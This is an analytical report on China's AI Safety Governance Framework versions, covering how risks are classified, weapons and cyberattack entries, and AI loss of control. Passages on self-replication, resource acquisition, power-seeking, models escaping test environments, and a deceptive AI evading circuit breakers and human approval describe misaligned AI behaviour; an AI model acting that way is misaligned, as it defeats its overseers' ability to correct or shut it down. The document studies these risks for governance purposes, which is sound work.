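Geopolitechs counts deepfakes as an application risk, although some of their harm seems to come from many uses together. One forged video may do little damage, but a flood of them can make people doubt genuine footage as well. The drafters could defend this classification on the grounds that people usually make forgeries to deceive, but don't install chatbots to cause unemployment. On that reasoning, the presence of a wrongdoer matters more to the sorting than the scale of the harm. Lin's summary puts disinformation, help with crime and possible weaponisation together under broader societal risks, which shows that a reader can easily sort by scale instead.

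Electricity use fits neither class well. Developers use large amounts of electricity to train a model before anyone applies it, so the risk isn't purely a "derivative risk from AI applications". One could call it inherent, since heavy computation is part of how the technology works. The drafters presumably put it in the third class because a single model's electricity use doesn't strain a national grid, but the whole industry's might.

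Moving a risk from "application" to "derivative" also changes the remedies matched with it. In version 1.0, a risk's place in the list determined its matching measures, and SESEC reports that the new classification reshaped the related sections of version 2.0. By version 3.0, the chapter on countermeasures had separate safeguards for each of the three classes, and the contents page gives the derivative class the fewest pages. The move is an improvement for labour-market effects, because content filters and user checks would not help with them. For deliberate discrimination by lenders, the new remedies could be less suitable if they address society in general and not the lender's conduct.

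Moving a risk to a different class doesn't by itself make it more or less serious. Version 2.0 grades seriousness separately, on five levels, based on where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. A "derivative" risk is therefore not necessarily less important, even though the later English contents page uses the word "secondary".

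## Where do weapons and cyberattacks sit in the lists?

Version 1.0 puts nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles in a single entry, "misuse of dual-use items and technologies". The entry is among the application risks, under real-world risks. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. Phosgene, for example, is used to make common plastics and was a poison gas in the First World War. The term comes from export control, the rules on what companies may sell abroad. China long had separate export regulations for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile goods, which probably explains why the entry lists missiles alongside the weapons they carry.

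The two neighbouring entries cover more ordinary risks. One is accidents and breakdowns where AI helps to run cars, power grids or banks. The other is crime, such as terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs. AI could teach people criminal techniques, hide what they have done or make tools for them. Nuclear weapons come straight after gambling and drugs in the list. Version 1.0 groups these risks by where the harm occurs, and both entries involve someone using AI for something the law already forbids. The weapons entry warns of "serious risks to national security, economic security, and public health security", while the crime entry mentions no consequences.

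The table of countermeasures at the end of version 1.0 does not reflect that difference. It lists limiting what an AI system can do and tracing what people use it for as the two technical measures for both weapons and ordinary crime.

### How AI could help an amateur

Version 1.0 warns of AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to design, synthesise, acquire or use these weapons. Lack of skill has always been one of the main protections against them. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent needs a workable method, the ingredients, the equipment and enough laboratory experience to survive the process. Much of the science is public, but it is scattered across technical papers that an amateur can't follow. A chatbot could collect it, explain it in plain language and suggest why an attempt failed.

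AI probably helps more with designing a weapon than with acquiring one, because it can't supply the ingredients. How much it helps also depends on the weapon. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to get that an AI tutor makes little difference to an amateur who wants to build a nuclear weapon. Biological weapons are the greater worry here because microbes multiply and a small sample can be enough to start from, so skill is a larger part of the obstacle. Version 1.0 makes none of these distinctions.

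The term "non-experts" also limits the entry mainly to individuals and small groups, because governments with weapons programmes already employ experts.

A terrorist's request to a chatbot for a nerve agent recipe would fall under at least three entries in version 1.0, including those on weapons, crime, and information and content safety. The crime entry names both terrorism and the teaching of criminal techniques. Under information and content safety, version 1.0 warns that a model without robust safeguards may give "illegal or damaging information" in reply to a harmful request. The table matches the content safety entry with only one technical measure, a mechanism that stops people from tampering with a running model.

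### Two entries for cyberattacks

Hacking appears in two groups. Under cyberspace risks, version 1.0 warns that AI can launch attacks automatically or make attackers more efficient. Its examples include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws that let an intruder in), cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The weapons entry also covers "cyber weapons", which find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically across a wide range of targets.

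Version 1.0 doesn't define a cyber weapon, and both entries mention vulnerabilities, so they presumably differ in scale. Using a chatbot to write a fake email from a bank belongs under cyberspace risks. A program that searches thousands of companies' computers for the same flaw and breaks into those that have it is closer to a cyber weapon. But criminals also use such programs, and version 1.0 gives no way to tell which entry covers that use.

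The choice matters because the two entries lead to different measures. For cyberattacks, the table again gives only the mechanism against tampering, which protects AI systems from hackers. It would protect other people from hackers who use AI only if the hackers had to alter a model before it would write malicious code, and many will just ask the model for the code. Cyber weapons get the two measures on limiting functions and tracing use, which are more relevant, although the tracing measure's only examples are weapons of mass destruction and missiles.

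There is still a case for the split, because most cyberattacks are fraud or nuisance, while a few could shut down a country's hospitals or electricity. The drafters put the worst kind beside the other weapons. In version 3.0, TC260 made the disruption of cybersecurity a separate group within the application class, with three entries. One is about attack skills spreading to people who can now give instructions in ordinary language, and might even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. Another is about defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, and so fall behind attackers who adapt. The last is about AI agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, which is really a case of AI slipping out of human control.

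### Version 2.0 and weapons knowledge

Version 2.0 keeps weapons among the application risks but renames the danger and explains how it could arise. The entry, which Jiang quotes at length in China Daily, concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. "Loss of control" here means that the people who guard dangerous knowledge can no longer contain it. Elsewhere, the framework uses the phrase for an AI that escapes human control.

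The route begins when developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems then add retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a set of documents or the web and gives the model the most relevant extracts to answer from. The system can therefore use documents that were never in its training data. Extremists or terrorists could then use it to learn what they need, and perhaps to design, manufacture, synthesise and use a weapon. The framework warns that this would undermine existing control regimes and threaten peace and security in every region.

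Version 1.0 didn't explain how an AI system would acquire knowledge about weapons. It focused on people without skill, whereas version 2.0 focuses on people with a motive. Version 1.0 described a threat to national security, and version 2.0 describes a threat to the international system for controlling weapons.

Sheehan and Singer call the entry perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI training "inevitably incorporates dual-use knowledge". In Jiang's version of the text, the drafters write only that the datasets "may include" such knowledge. Sheehan and Singer's stronger claim is probably true, since a model that can teach university chemistry has learned a good deal that also applies to chemical weapons. But the drafters don't make that claim, and their recommendation to keep sensitive weapons data out of training would make little sense if they thought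 its inclusion was inevitable.

Neither version's weapons entry names radiological weapons, such as "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Western governments and AI companies usually refer to CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Sheehan and Singer use that label for version 2.0, but the passages they quote list nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as Jiang's do. The omission may not matter much in practice. The measure on training data gives its weapons as examples of "high-risk fields", so a developer could reasonably include radiological ones. The hard part of making a dirty bomb is also getting the radioactive material, and a chatbot is little help with that.

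Hong Yanqing gives the weapons entry more weight than its place in the list suggests. In the explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong's two examples of existential risks are the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

### The concern in arms control

In November 2025, two months after version 2.0, the State Council Information Office also flagged both AI and dual-use chemicals in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. White papers set out government policy, so this one has more political authority than a technical document from a standards committee.

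Arms control works mainly on governments and materials, through treaties, inspections and export licences, while the framework works mainly on companies and the information their models can provide. A terrorist needs both knowledge and materials, so a chemical supplier that checks its customers could stop an attack even if every AI safeguard had failed. None of version 1.0's technical measures against weapons deals with materials. Version 2.0's entry on weapons at least connects the framework to arms control by treating AI as a threat to existing controls.

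Foreign-policy researchers in China have studied the same question. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn that terrorist organisations and international criminal gangs could use advanced AI to threaten peace and security. The report followed talks in Munich in February 2026 with two foreign organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. One chapter covers terrorists' use of highly capable language models, and another covers whether China and the United States can contain the danger. The report's focus on non-state actors is similar to version 2.0's focus on extremists and terrorists, and suggests that Chinese experts see this as a risk they share with foreign governments.

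### What each measure could stop

Version 1.0 has three technical measures that bear directly on weapons. The most specific calls for developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from their training data. Sheehan and Singer quote a nearly identical measure from version 2.0, so the drafters described the danger more fully but kept nearly the same measure against it.

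Excluding data from training has a big advantage over a rule that tells the model to refuse. A clever user may talk a model out of following the rule, but nobody can get it to reveal what it never learned, even after the developer has published its weights and can no longer watch how people use it. The table in version 1.0 also pairs this measure with data leakage, which makes sense for the same reason.

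The measure would work best on specialised documents, such as production notes for a particular agent, and much less well on general science. The chemistry behind nerve agents is close to that behind some pesticides, and the methods used to study a virus for a vaccine can also help someone make it more dangerous. A developer who removed all such material would have a model that is poor at medicine or farming. Version 1.0 doesn't specify where "sensitive" begins, so each developer has to decide.

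Retrieval is the more serious gap, and version 2.0 itself describes it. Leaving a document out of training doesn't help much if the system can look it up when a user asks. The developer would also have to filter what the system can search, or check its answers. Someone who has downloaded an open model can also connect it to any documents they like or train it further on them. The rule on training data therefore covers the beginning of the route described in version 2.0's entry and little of the rest.

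The measure on functions calls for service limits that fit each user's "actual application scenarios" and for the removal of features that people might abuse. This suits narrow products. A bank's customer service chatbot has no reason to discuss microbiology, so the provider can block the topic with almost no loss to users. A general assistant is much harder to limit because people buy it to answer questions on everything, including chemistry homework. Cyber weapons raise the same problem. A company's security staff need to find flaws in software in order to fix them, so removing that ability would hurt defenders too.

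The third measure is to improve the ability to trace the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. This idea also comes from export control, where sellers of sensitive machinery have to find out who will use it and for what. An AI service could similarly check who its customers are, keep records of their requests and look for suspicious patterns. Version 1.0's guidelines for service providers support this by recommending real-time risk monitoring, prompt reports to the authorities about safety incidents, and contracts that allow a provider to cut off customers who misuse the service.

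Tracing could catch a careless plotter and might deter others. A patient plotter who spreads innocent-looking questions over several months and services would be harder to catch, because no single provider would see the pattern. Like the other measures advised for service providers, tracing fails when someone runs a model on a private computer.

These measures are more useful together than separately. A terrorist using a commercial chatbot would have to overcome the model's missing knowledge, its limited functions and possible monitoring by the provider. With a downloaded model, only the missing knowledge would still be an obstacle.

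### Whether any test is attached

Version 1.0 recommends plenty of testing, but none of it is specifically about weapons. It advises developers to run safety tests regularly, define the goals and scope beforehand, use varied test data, try models out in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and write detailed reports. The guidelines don't include testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or specify what result should delay a release. Version 1.0's only threshold, for registering AI systems, has no figure and would measure a system's general power, not its knowledge of weapons.

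Version 2.0's five levels of seriousness don't seem to include a separate test for weapons, since neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer mention one when they describe the grading.

Several leading AI developers have gone further on this point in their voluntary safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these frameworks focus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. Many describe tests for dangerous capabilities and set tiers or thresholds of risk. For example, a company might decide to add stronger safeguards before release if its model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

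The comparison isn't entirely fair to TC260, because a company writing about its own models can be more exact than a committee advising a whole industry. The companies' frameworks also differ in how they define their thresholds, how often they test and what they promise to do afterwards, which ranges from pausing development to deleting a model's weights. But a threshold at least lets outsiders ask whether a model has crossed it. Under version 1.0, neither TC260 nor anyone else could judge whether a developer had done enough about weapons, except by checking its training data.

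Researchers can test the claim that AI greatly lowers the skill an amateur needs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

Those models were current when TC260 was finishing version 2.0, so the result counts against the strong wording of version 1.0, at least for practical work in biology. It is weaker evidence about designing a weapon, which involves more reading and planning, and a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. AI models have also improved a lot since mid-2025, so the finding may be out of date.

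The evidence on cyberattacks is more worrying. TC260 notes in version 3.0 that, in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly carried out simulated multi-step attacks on their own and broken out of their test environments. A model can do all the work of hacking on a computer, without physical materials or manual skill. Yet the technical measure for cyberattacks in version 1.0 is the weakest discussed here, since it protects the model rather than the victims.

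## Where do loss of control and self-replication sit?

Version 1.0 ends its list with a one-sentence entry on AI becoming uncontrollable. TC260 warns that because AI is developing fast, a system might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

These five things differ in kind. Acquiring resources means getting hold of computing power, money or online accounts that nobody gave the system. Self-replication means setting up a working copy on another machine. An engineer could find traces of either in a computer's logs. Self-awareness is a state of mind, and scientists have no agreed way to detect it. Seeking power is an aim that could lie behind many actions, such as an AI giving itself administrator rights. Seizing control is the outcome that makes the others frightening. The framework doesn't explain whether each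 step leads to the next, or whether one alone would count.

Self-replication has the clearest technical meaning. An AI model is a large file of parameters, called weights, and some software to run it. To copy itself, a model would have to access that file, find another computer with enough chips, transfer the file there, run it, and then keep the new machine paid for or hidden. Switching off a server stops only the copy on that server, so a model that can do all this is much harder to shut down. A model with published weights could skip the first step, because anyone can download the file.

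The entry's title places uncontrollable AI "in the future", which already looks dated for self-replication. According to the newsletter writer thomaster, in *Don't Say I Didn't Warn You*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that success rates on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Such tests show what a model can do when given the task, but not that it would try unprompted.

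### A single technical measure

The table at the end of version 1.0 matches uncontrollable AI with one technical measure: AI systems in key sectors, such as government and health, should have efficient emergency controls. It matches this measure and one other with the risk that attitudes to work, fertility and education will change.

Emergency controls make sense for a power grid, where operators can cut off a load-balancing AI that starts issuing wrong commands and run the grid by hand. But these controls fit the entry badly, because an AI that gathers resources and copies itself needn't be in a key sector. It could be a model inside a developer's laboratory or an office assistant with internet access. Emergency controls are also used only once something has gone wrong, and by then another copy may be running elsewhere.

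Other parts of version 1.0 would help more. Protecting a model's parameters from theft also makes it harder for the model to send them out itself. Operators who look for "malicious consumption of computing resources" might notice a copy of the model running. Under the guidelines, users in key sectors should ensure that AI products operate under human authorisation and control. But the table doesn't connect any of these measures to uncontrollable AI. The closest measure in its governance column is the plan to register systems above a threshold of computing power, which would at least let regulators know which systems to watch.

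### Version 2.0 expects sudden leaps

A year later, the drafters rewrote the entry for version 2.0 and moved it to the new derivative class. In Jiang's translation, they can't rule out sudden, "beyond-expectation" leaps in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek external power, and so compete with humanity for control. These five elements and their order are unchanged, but the cause is now an abrupt jump rather than fast development.

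Steady progress gives developers some warning, since they can test each model and expect the next to be somewhat more capable. If capabilities jump instead, existing tests and safeguards might be useless, and developers would have little time to build new ones. The drafters had just seen reasoning models exceed expectations, which may explain the new wording.

Measurements so far show very fast growth more than sudden jumps. thomaster cites UK Government Office for Science figures on the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours by February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The office stresses that this is a benchmark for one kind of task. Still, growth at that rate could surprise a regulator almost as easily as a sudden jump, so the entry is worth taking seriously even if no such jump occurs.

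The heading also changed. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), quotes the new English heading as "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control". Self-awareness, previously in the middle of a list, now comes first in the heading.

The Chinese original is worded more cautiously than the English translation. Its heading puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks, which the English drops. The Chinese sentence lists the steps one after another, while the English adds that this "could drive AI to seek external power". English readers may conclude that TC260 expects self-awareness to cause a struggle for power, which is not in the Chinese text.

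The loss-of-control entry fits imperfectly in the derivative class. None of the other risks there, such as job losses or emotional dependence on chatbots, involves an AI acting against people. The class covers the effects of using AI, but a model could escape control in a laboratory before any customer had used it.

### Human control in the rest of version 2.0

Version 2.0 does more about loss of control outside its risk list than inside it, by adding a fifth governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. As Tsinghua CISS quotes it, the principle calls for preventing risks that "could threaten the survival and development of humanity" and for keeping AI always under human control. The four principles in version 1.0 didn't mention loss of control. Because a principle applies to the whole framework, the issue is no longer covered only by one entry near the end of a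 list.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calls this a "major leap" in governance, Jiang reports. Wang thinks the core objective has shifted from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. That seems too strong for a document with nearly thirty risks, most of which don't involve AI escaping human control. Wang was also writing on the website of the CAC, which guided the drafting. The new principle is still a real change, and its language has reached the top of the government. *MIRI's Promising Signals on AI Governance from China (2026)*, a memo from an American institute that warns of extinction from AI, quotes Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control".

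A new appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", puts loss of control first on its list, according to Sheehan and Singer. It calls for a "human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. In a hospital, for example, a surgeon might have to approve any operation an AI proposes. But someone who has to approve hundreds of proposals an hour will soon approve them without reading them. The effectiveness of such a rule therefore depends heavily on which stages count as critical, and on whether the person in charge has the time and knowledge to refuse.

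For extreme situations, the drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically when some reading passes a limit. One-click control presumably lets a person stop the system, or take it over, with a single command. Chinese officials had wanted something like this since at least 2023, when Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", as quoted by MIRI.

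The circuit breaker and stop button are more specific than the "emergency management and control measures" of version 1.0, and they would work well against a system that has plainly gone wrong. They are less reliable against an AI that is trying to escape control. An AI that hides what it is doing may never trigger the circuit breaker, and a stop button works only on machines that the operator controls. Both are most useful before an AI has copied itself, so someone has to notice the problem early.

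Version 2.0, unlike version 1.0, recommends that developers regularly test whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. In the English text that Tsinghua CISS quotes, developers "will be required" to run these tests, but the Chinese has no word for "required", and the framework isn't binding. The recommendation doesn't specify which tests to run or what results should delay a release.

All these measures rest on the assumption that developers can build very capable systems and still keep control of them. That matches CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

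### Three meanings of one phrase

Readers who search the English texts for "loss of control" will find it attached to three different dangers.

| Meaning | Who loses control | Example | Where the drafters use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | The people operating a system | A self-driving car stops obeying commands after an attack | Version 1.0, traditional economic and social security risks |
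| Spread of weapons knowledge | The authorities that guard dangerous knowledge | An extremist learns about nerve agents from a chatbot | Version 2.0, the weapons entry |
| Escape | Humans in general | An AI copies itself to computers that nobody is watching | Version 2.0, the entry on self-awareness, and the similar last entry of version 1.0 |

Li Qiang, a scholar of military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, defined the Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), in the glossary for Tsinghua CISS. Li found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing and based one on ordinary usage. Under Li's definition, an AI system is out of control if it doesn't operate according to the objectives humans intended, or if humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

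The definition is very broad because meeting either half is enough. A hospital chatbot that invents a drug dosage would count, because it has failed to do what its makers intended, even though the hospital could switch it off at any time. The half about oversight is much closer to what people fear from runaway AI.

The definition doesn't cover the spread of weapons knowledge, where the AI may be working perfectly and obeying its user. Li still quotes the version 2.0 entry on that risk, alongside a fourth use of "loss of control" from a 2025 white paper on AI agents. In "behavioural loss of control", an agent leaves its planned course, for instance because its objective function (the score it tries to maximise) doesn't match what its makers wanted. Such an agent does the wrong thing competently, without breaking down or rebelling.

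Li also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. It has "effective control" only if it directly ordered the particular act. By these tests, a company that builds and runs an AI agent has overall control of it, but if the agent breaks into another firm's computers during a routine job without being ordered to, the company lacks effective control at that moment. On this view, control is a matter of degree and can be lost for a single action.

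Western researchers also divide up the term "loss of control". *All Governances Papers*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes one of its reports, which compares definitions from AI, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity and proposes three categories: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. As the names suggest, these are grades of one danger, whereas TC260 uses the same phrase for three separate dangers.

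The shared phrase makes it easy to overcount the framework's measures against loss of control. One governance measure in version 2.0, on building consensus about loss-of-control risks, begins with tighter checks on who uses AI for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work and ends with developers testing their models for loss of control. The checks are meant to stop terrorists and would do very little about an AI that escapes.

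### Where the idea came from

TC260 was writing about AI that develops without its programmers' involvement well before 2024. Its *AI Security Standardization White Paper* (October 2019), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the black-box nature of neural networks to two properties. One is "emergence", in which complex behaviour arises from simple rules, so nobody can trace it to a single cause. The other is "autonomy", in which deep-learning algorithms "learn and evolve" from huge amounts of data without a programmer's intervention.

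This is self-improvement in a weak sense, because the algorithm gets better at its task as it sees more data but doesn't redesign itself. The passage treats the problem as one of explaining decisions and doesn't suggest a struggle for power. Version 3.0 was the first to warn of recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up its own development.

Two other parts of the 2019 paper come closer to the later entry on uncontrollable AI. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "self-aware AI" that can reach the human level. Its survey of AI ethics lists the principles that researchers agreed at Asilomar, California, in 2017, which include "human control" and "non-subversion". The committee was therefore already using the main ideas in the later entry, but in separate places: autonomy in the analysis of algorithms, self-awareness in the definition of AGI, and human control under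 ethics.

In February 2024, according to Ng, TC260 urged providers of generative AI in a technical document to pay close attention to long-term risks, including deceptiveness, self-replication and self-modification. In May, the first draft of the standard based on that document left out long-term risks. Version 1.0 restored self-replication in September. Its entry on uncontrollable AI also added self-awareness but left out deceptiveness and self-modification.

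### Why the drafters filed it under ethics

Habit is the most likely reason. By 2024, Chinese standards writers had been reading about human control in ethics codes for years. The 2019 paper's survey of such codes also includes a British parliamentary committee's rule that AI should never have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy, or deceive" people. *DigiChina's Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts) (2019)*, a translation from Stanford University, similarly treats security fears and ethical worries about AI as a single history, from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017.

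Uncontrollable AI also fit poorly in the other application groups because it doesn't belong to cyberspace, isn't a familiar kind of crime or accident, and has little to do with what people believe.

Version 1.0 classes uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk but, oddly, doesn't link it to the framework's governance measure on ethics. That measure calls for ethical review standards and for keeping the design of AI in line with human values, which is roughly what researchers mean by alignment. The table lists the measure beside the risks from models and algorithms, so a developer who looked up uncontrollable AI would miss it.

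Classifying self-replication as an ethical risk may also have done some harm. In many companies, a review board handles ethics while engineers handle faults and attacks, so the label can lead engineers to leave self-replication to someone else, although preventing it is mostly their job. Version 2.0 moved the entry to the derivative class, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Does an AI need to be self-aware to escape?

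The most serious objection to the entry is that an AI could escape control without being self-aware. In 1988 the Morris worm, a short program released by a student, copied itself across the early internet and severely slowed thousands of computers, though nobody thinks it was self-aware. Acquiring resources doesn't require self-awareness either. More computing power and money help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them.

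Before version 1.0 came out, leading researchers had already described loss of control without referring to AI self-awareness. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, May 2024) warned of an irreversible loss of human control over systems that act and pursue goals on their own. The prominent Chinese scholars Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin co-wrote the paper, so the drafters very likely knew this way of describing the risk. The *Safety Security Framework (2025)*, a risk policy posted by the AI evaluation group METR, defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication, deception and power-seeking as possible causes and doesn't mention self-awareness.

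Including self-awareness creates two practical problems. A developer can test whether a model copies itself, but not whether it is conscious, so a company could argue that the entry doesn't apply to its products. Readers who think machine consciousness is science fiction may also dismiss the testable parts of the entry. Version 2.0 made both problems worse by putting self-awareness in the heading.

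The drafters could reply that the framework never says an AI must be self-aware before it can escape. In Chinese, self-awareness is one item in a series that can be read as a list of warning signs. If the committee still thought of AGI as "self-aware AI", as it did in 2019, the term may mean little more than human-level intelligence. The quotation marks around it in the Chinese heading support this reading, although the sentence below the heading uses the term without them.

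Self-awareness can also simply mean that a model is able to work out that it is an AI and that someone is testing it, whether or not it has any experiences. This sense matters for control because such a model could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. The *Safety Security Framework* lists a similar idea, "self-reasoning", among its causes.

The best evidence for the defence is how Li, a Chinese expert, read the entry. Li took version 2.0's description of self-aware AI as the starting point for the Tsinghua definition, but that definition doesn't mention awareness. The principle, the appendix and the circuit breakers, as quoted, don't depend on awareness either. The wording is poor, but it probably hasn't misled the specialists who will turn the framework into standards. It is more likely to mislead company managers and foreign readers, who see only the heading.

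"Deceptiveness" would have been the better word to keep from the February 2024 document. Human approval, regular testing and circuit breakers all rely on people seeing what a system is doing, and an AI that deceives them can defeat all three. In June 2025, three months before version 2.0 came out, Yao gave the same warning, and MIRI quotes him as expecting that large models, once intelligent enough, "will deceive people".

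## Where do cognitive, ethical and social-stability risks sit?

In version 1.0, TC260 divides the use of AI to deceive people between two groups of application risks. Forgeries and harmful text are cyberspace risks, while organised campaigns to change what a population believes are cognitive risks. Discrimination and social upheaval are in the ethical group.

### Harmful content and ideological security

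"Information and content safety" is the first of the application risks, and it covers harms to both individuals and the state. False medical advice can kill someone. A chatbot can reveal a stranger's private details or reproduce a writer's work without permission. The framework also lists threats to national security and to "ideological security", which in Chinese official usage means keeping the Communist Party's guiding ideas dominant over rival ones.

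The framework puts false content and ideologically dangerous content in the same sentence, but content can be one without the other. An accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would mislead nobody, yet a Chinese company whose chatbot gave one would be in serious trouble. The entry therefore covers both a patient's need for correct answers and an official's wish for politically acceptable ones.

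For this risk, the countermeasure table lists only the mechanism against tampering, which won't achieve much because models can produce harmful text without being tampered with. The framework places two more useful measures in other groups, with clear labels on AI output under the inherent risks from AI systems and detection of untruthful output under cognitive risks.

Labelling comes up again among the governance measures that apply to every application risk. The framework calls for standards for explicit labels, which people can see, such as a caption under a picture, and for implicit labels, which in practice are usually data in the file that software can read.

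A neighbouring entry covers people who can't tell whether they are talking to a machine or whether a video is real. It also covers generated faces and voices that get past identity checks, so a bank could be a victim as well as its customers. Labels help when the company that made the content is honest, but fraudsters won't add them. Version 2.0 also recommends deepfake detection tools for government information disclosure and for collecting court evidence, Jiang reports. Detection doesn't need the forger's cooperation, although a forger may be able to test a video on similar tools and alter it until it passes.

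### Information cocoons

An information cocoon forms when people see only news and opinions that match what they already like. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in the 2000s, and it became a common complaint in China about apps that choose stories by algorithm. The AI Safety Governance Framework says AI will make cocoons worse, because it can work out users' needs, habits and intentions and tailor information to them. After a reader opens two stories about burglary, for example, an app might offer ten more, all of them true, and the reader might conclude that the city is dangerous.

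This mainly harms users by narrowing their view of the world. But the framework also says that AI can analyse "mainstream public awareness" over a period, which concerns the whole population. A company that records what hundreds of millions of people ask its chatbot could learn what worries the public before the government does. The framework doesn't state that concern, but it would explain the phrase.

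The one technical measure for information cocoons calls for strict action against the abuse of systems that mine users' questions to profile their identity, preferences and mindset. Less profiling would give apps less data for personalising content, but it wouldn't make anyone's news more varied. A cocoon can also form without abuse, when an app supplies what its users seem to enjoy. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that binding rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since 2022, so the drafters may have felt little need to add more.

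### Cognitive warfare

Cognitive warfare is an attempt to weaken an opponent by changing what its people believe. The framework warns that AI can make and spread fake news, images and videos, promote terrorism and extremism, and help someone interfere in another country's affairs. It also warns of social media bots that gain "discourse power" and "agenda-setting power". Discourse power, a common term in Chinese politics, is the ability to get one's own account of events accepted. Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide what people argue about. For example, a thousand fake accounts complaining about the same food scandal can get people talking about it, even if they convince nobody of anything specific.

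The state is the main victim in this entry, since the text refers to sovereignty and social systems, and the citizens whose values change are the means of attack. The entry is presumably about foreign campaigns against China, but its literal wording also covers campaigns run from China, such as the network of fake accounts that Meta linked in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

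The framework lists three technical measures against cognitive warfare. One is more research on tools that detect AI-generated content, which could help platforms find bots. Another is the limit on profiling, which makes sense because a propagandist who knows people's fears can tailor a message to each of them. But both measures depend on domestic companies, and a foreign agency can profile people with its own software.

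The remaining measure is to identify "unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate outputs" and regulate them according to the law. This would do little against a foreign campaign that uses its own model, but it would do a good deal to control what Chinese chatbots say. "Unexpected" is broader than the other two terms because an accurate output can still be unexpected, and the framework doesn't specify whose expectations count.

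### Discrimination and the intelligence divide

The first ethical risk is that companies or officials will use AI to sort people by behaviour, status, wealth or personality and then treat some groups worse. The framework calls this discrimination "systematical and structural", meaning that it is built into how institutions work. For example, a bank could turn away all poor applicants even if none of its staff disliked poor people.

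The measure for this risk calls for filtering training data and checking outputs, and it lists eight grounds of discrimination: ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health. Regional discrimination is a problem in China, where in 2019 a Hangzhou court ruled against a resort company that had rejected a job applicant for coming from Henan province. The list omits wealth, social status and personality, although the risk entry includes all three. The words "among others" leave room for other grounds, so the measure doesn't exclude the poor borrower, but a developer who works through the list could easily overlook poverty.

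The same entry covers the "intelligence divide", the gap between regions that benefit from AI and regions that don't. The framework doesn't specify whether these are Chinese provinces or parts of the world. Filtering data for prejudice doesn't address this gap, because a poor county needs computers, connections and trained staff. Only the governance measures come close to addressing it, with calls for training AI safety specialists and for giving developing countries a greater voice in AI governance.

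### The traditional social order

In Marxist theory, which Chinese officials study, new tools change the relations of production (who owns what, and who works for whom), which in turn shape what people believe. In the entry on the traditional social order, AI likewise transforms production, industries reorganise, and views on "employment, fertility, and education" change, which threatens the stability of that order.

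This entry is harder to assess than the ones around it because it doesn't identify who is harmed. Someone who decides against having children to keep a career may not feel harmed. The harm is easier to see from the government's perspective, since China's population has been shrinking since 2022 and officials want more births. The framework also doesn't specify which new views are a concern or why AI would produce them, and AI that did the housework might instead lead people to want more children.

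Its row in the table lists the anti-discrimination filter and the emergency controls for AI in key sectors. Neither would affect anyone's opinion about marriage or school, so they are probably listed because they were the measures available for the ethical group.

### Social stability has no heading of its own

The Chinese government works constantly to prevent protest and unrest, a task commonly called *weiwen* (维稳), or "stability maintenance". None of the seven groups in version 1.0 is about stability, and the phrase "social stability" doesn't occur in the official English text, but the idea appears in entries from three groups.

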